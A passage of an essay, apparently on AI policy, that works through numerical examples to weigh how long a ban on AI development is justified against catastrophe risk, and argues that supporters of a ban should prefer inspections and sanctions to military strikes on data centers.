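Suppose a ban would lower the risk from 10 percent to 2 percent. If all deaths count equally, a delay of up to about ten years is justified. If a death from AI counts five times as much, the limit is about 50 years. Suppose instead, as Barnett might, that the risk is only 1 percent and the ban would halve it. The limits are about eight months and a little over three years. In this example, the disagreement about the danger matters more than the disagreement about whether killing is worse than preventing a rescue. Barnett is therefore right that we cannot work out how long to wait from philosophy alone.

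The extra weight applies only where a ban blocks help. If a strike on a data center kills 50 technicians, the governments that ordered it have killed them, and those deaths count as fully as deaths that an AI company causes. So do deaths in any war that the strike starts. Supporters of a ban who rely on the difference between killing and failing to save therefore have a strong reason to prefer inspections and sanctions to bombing, even if that makes the ban somewhat easier to evade.
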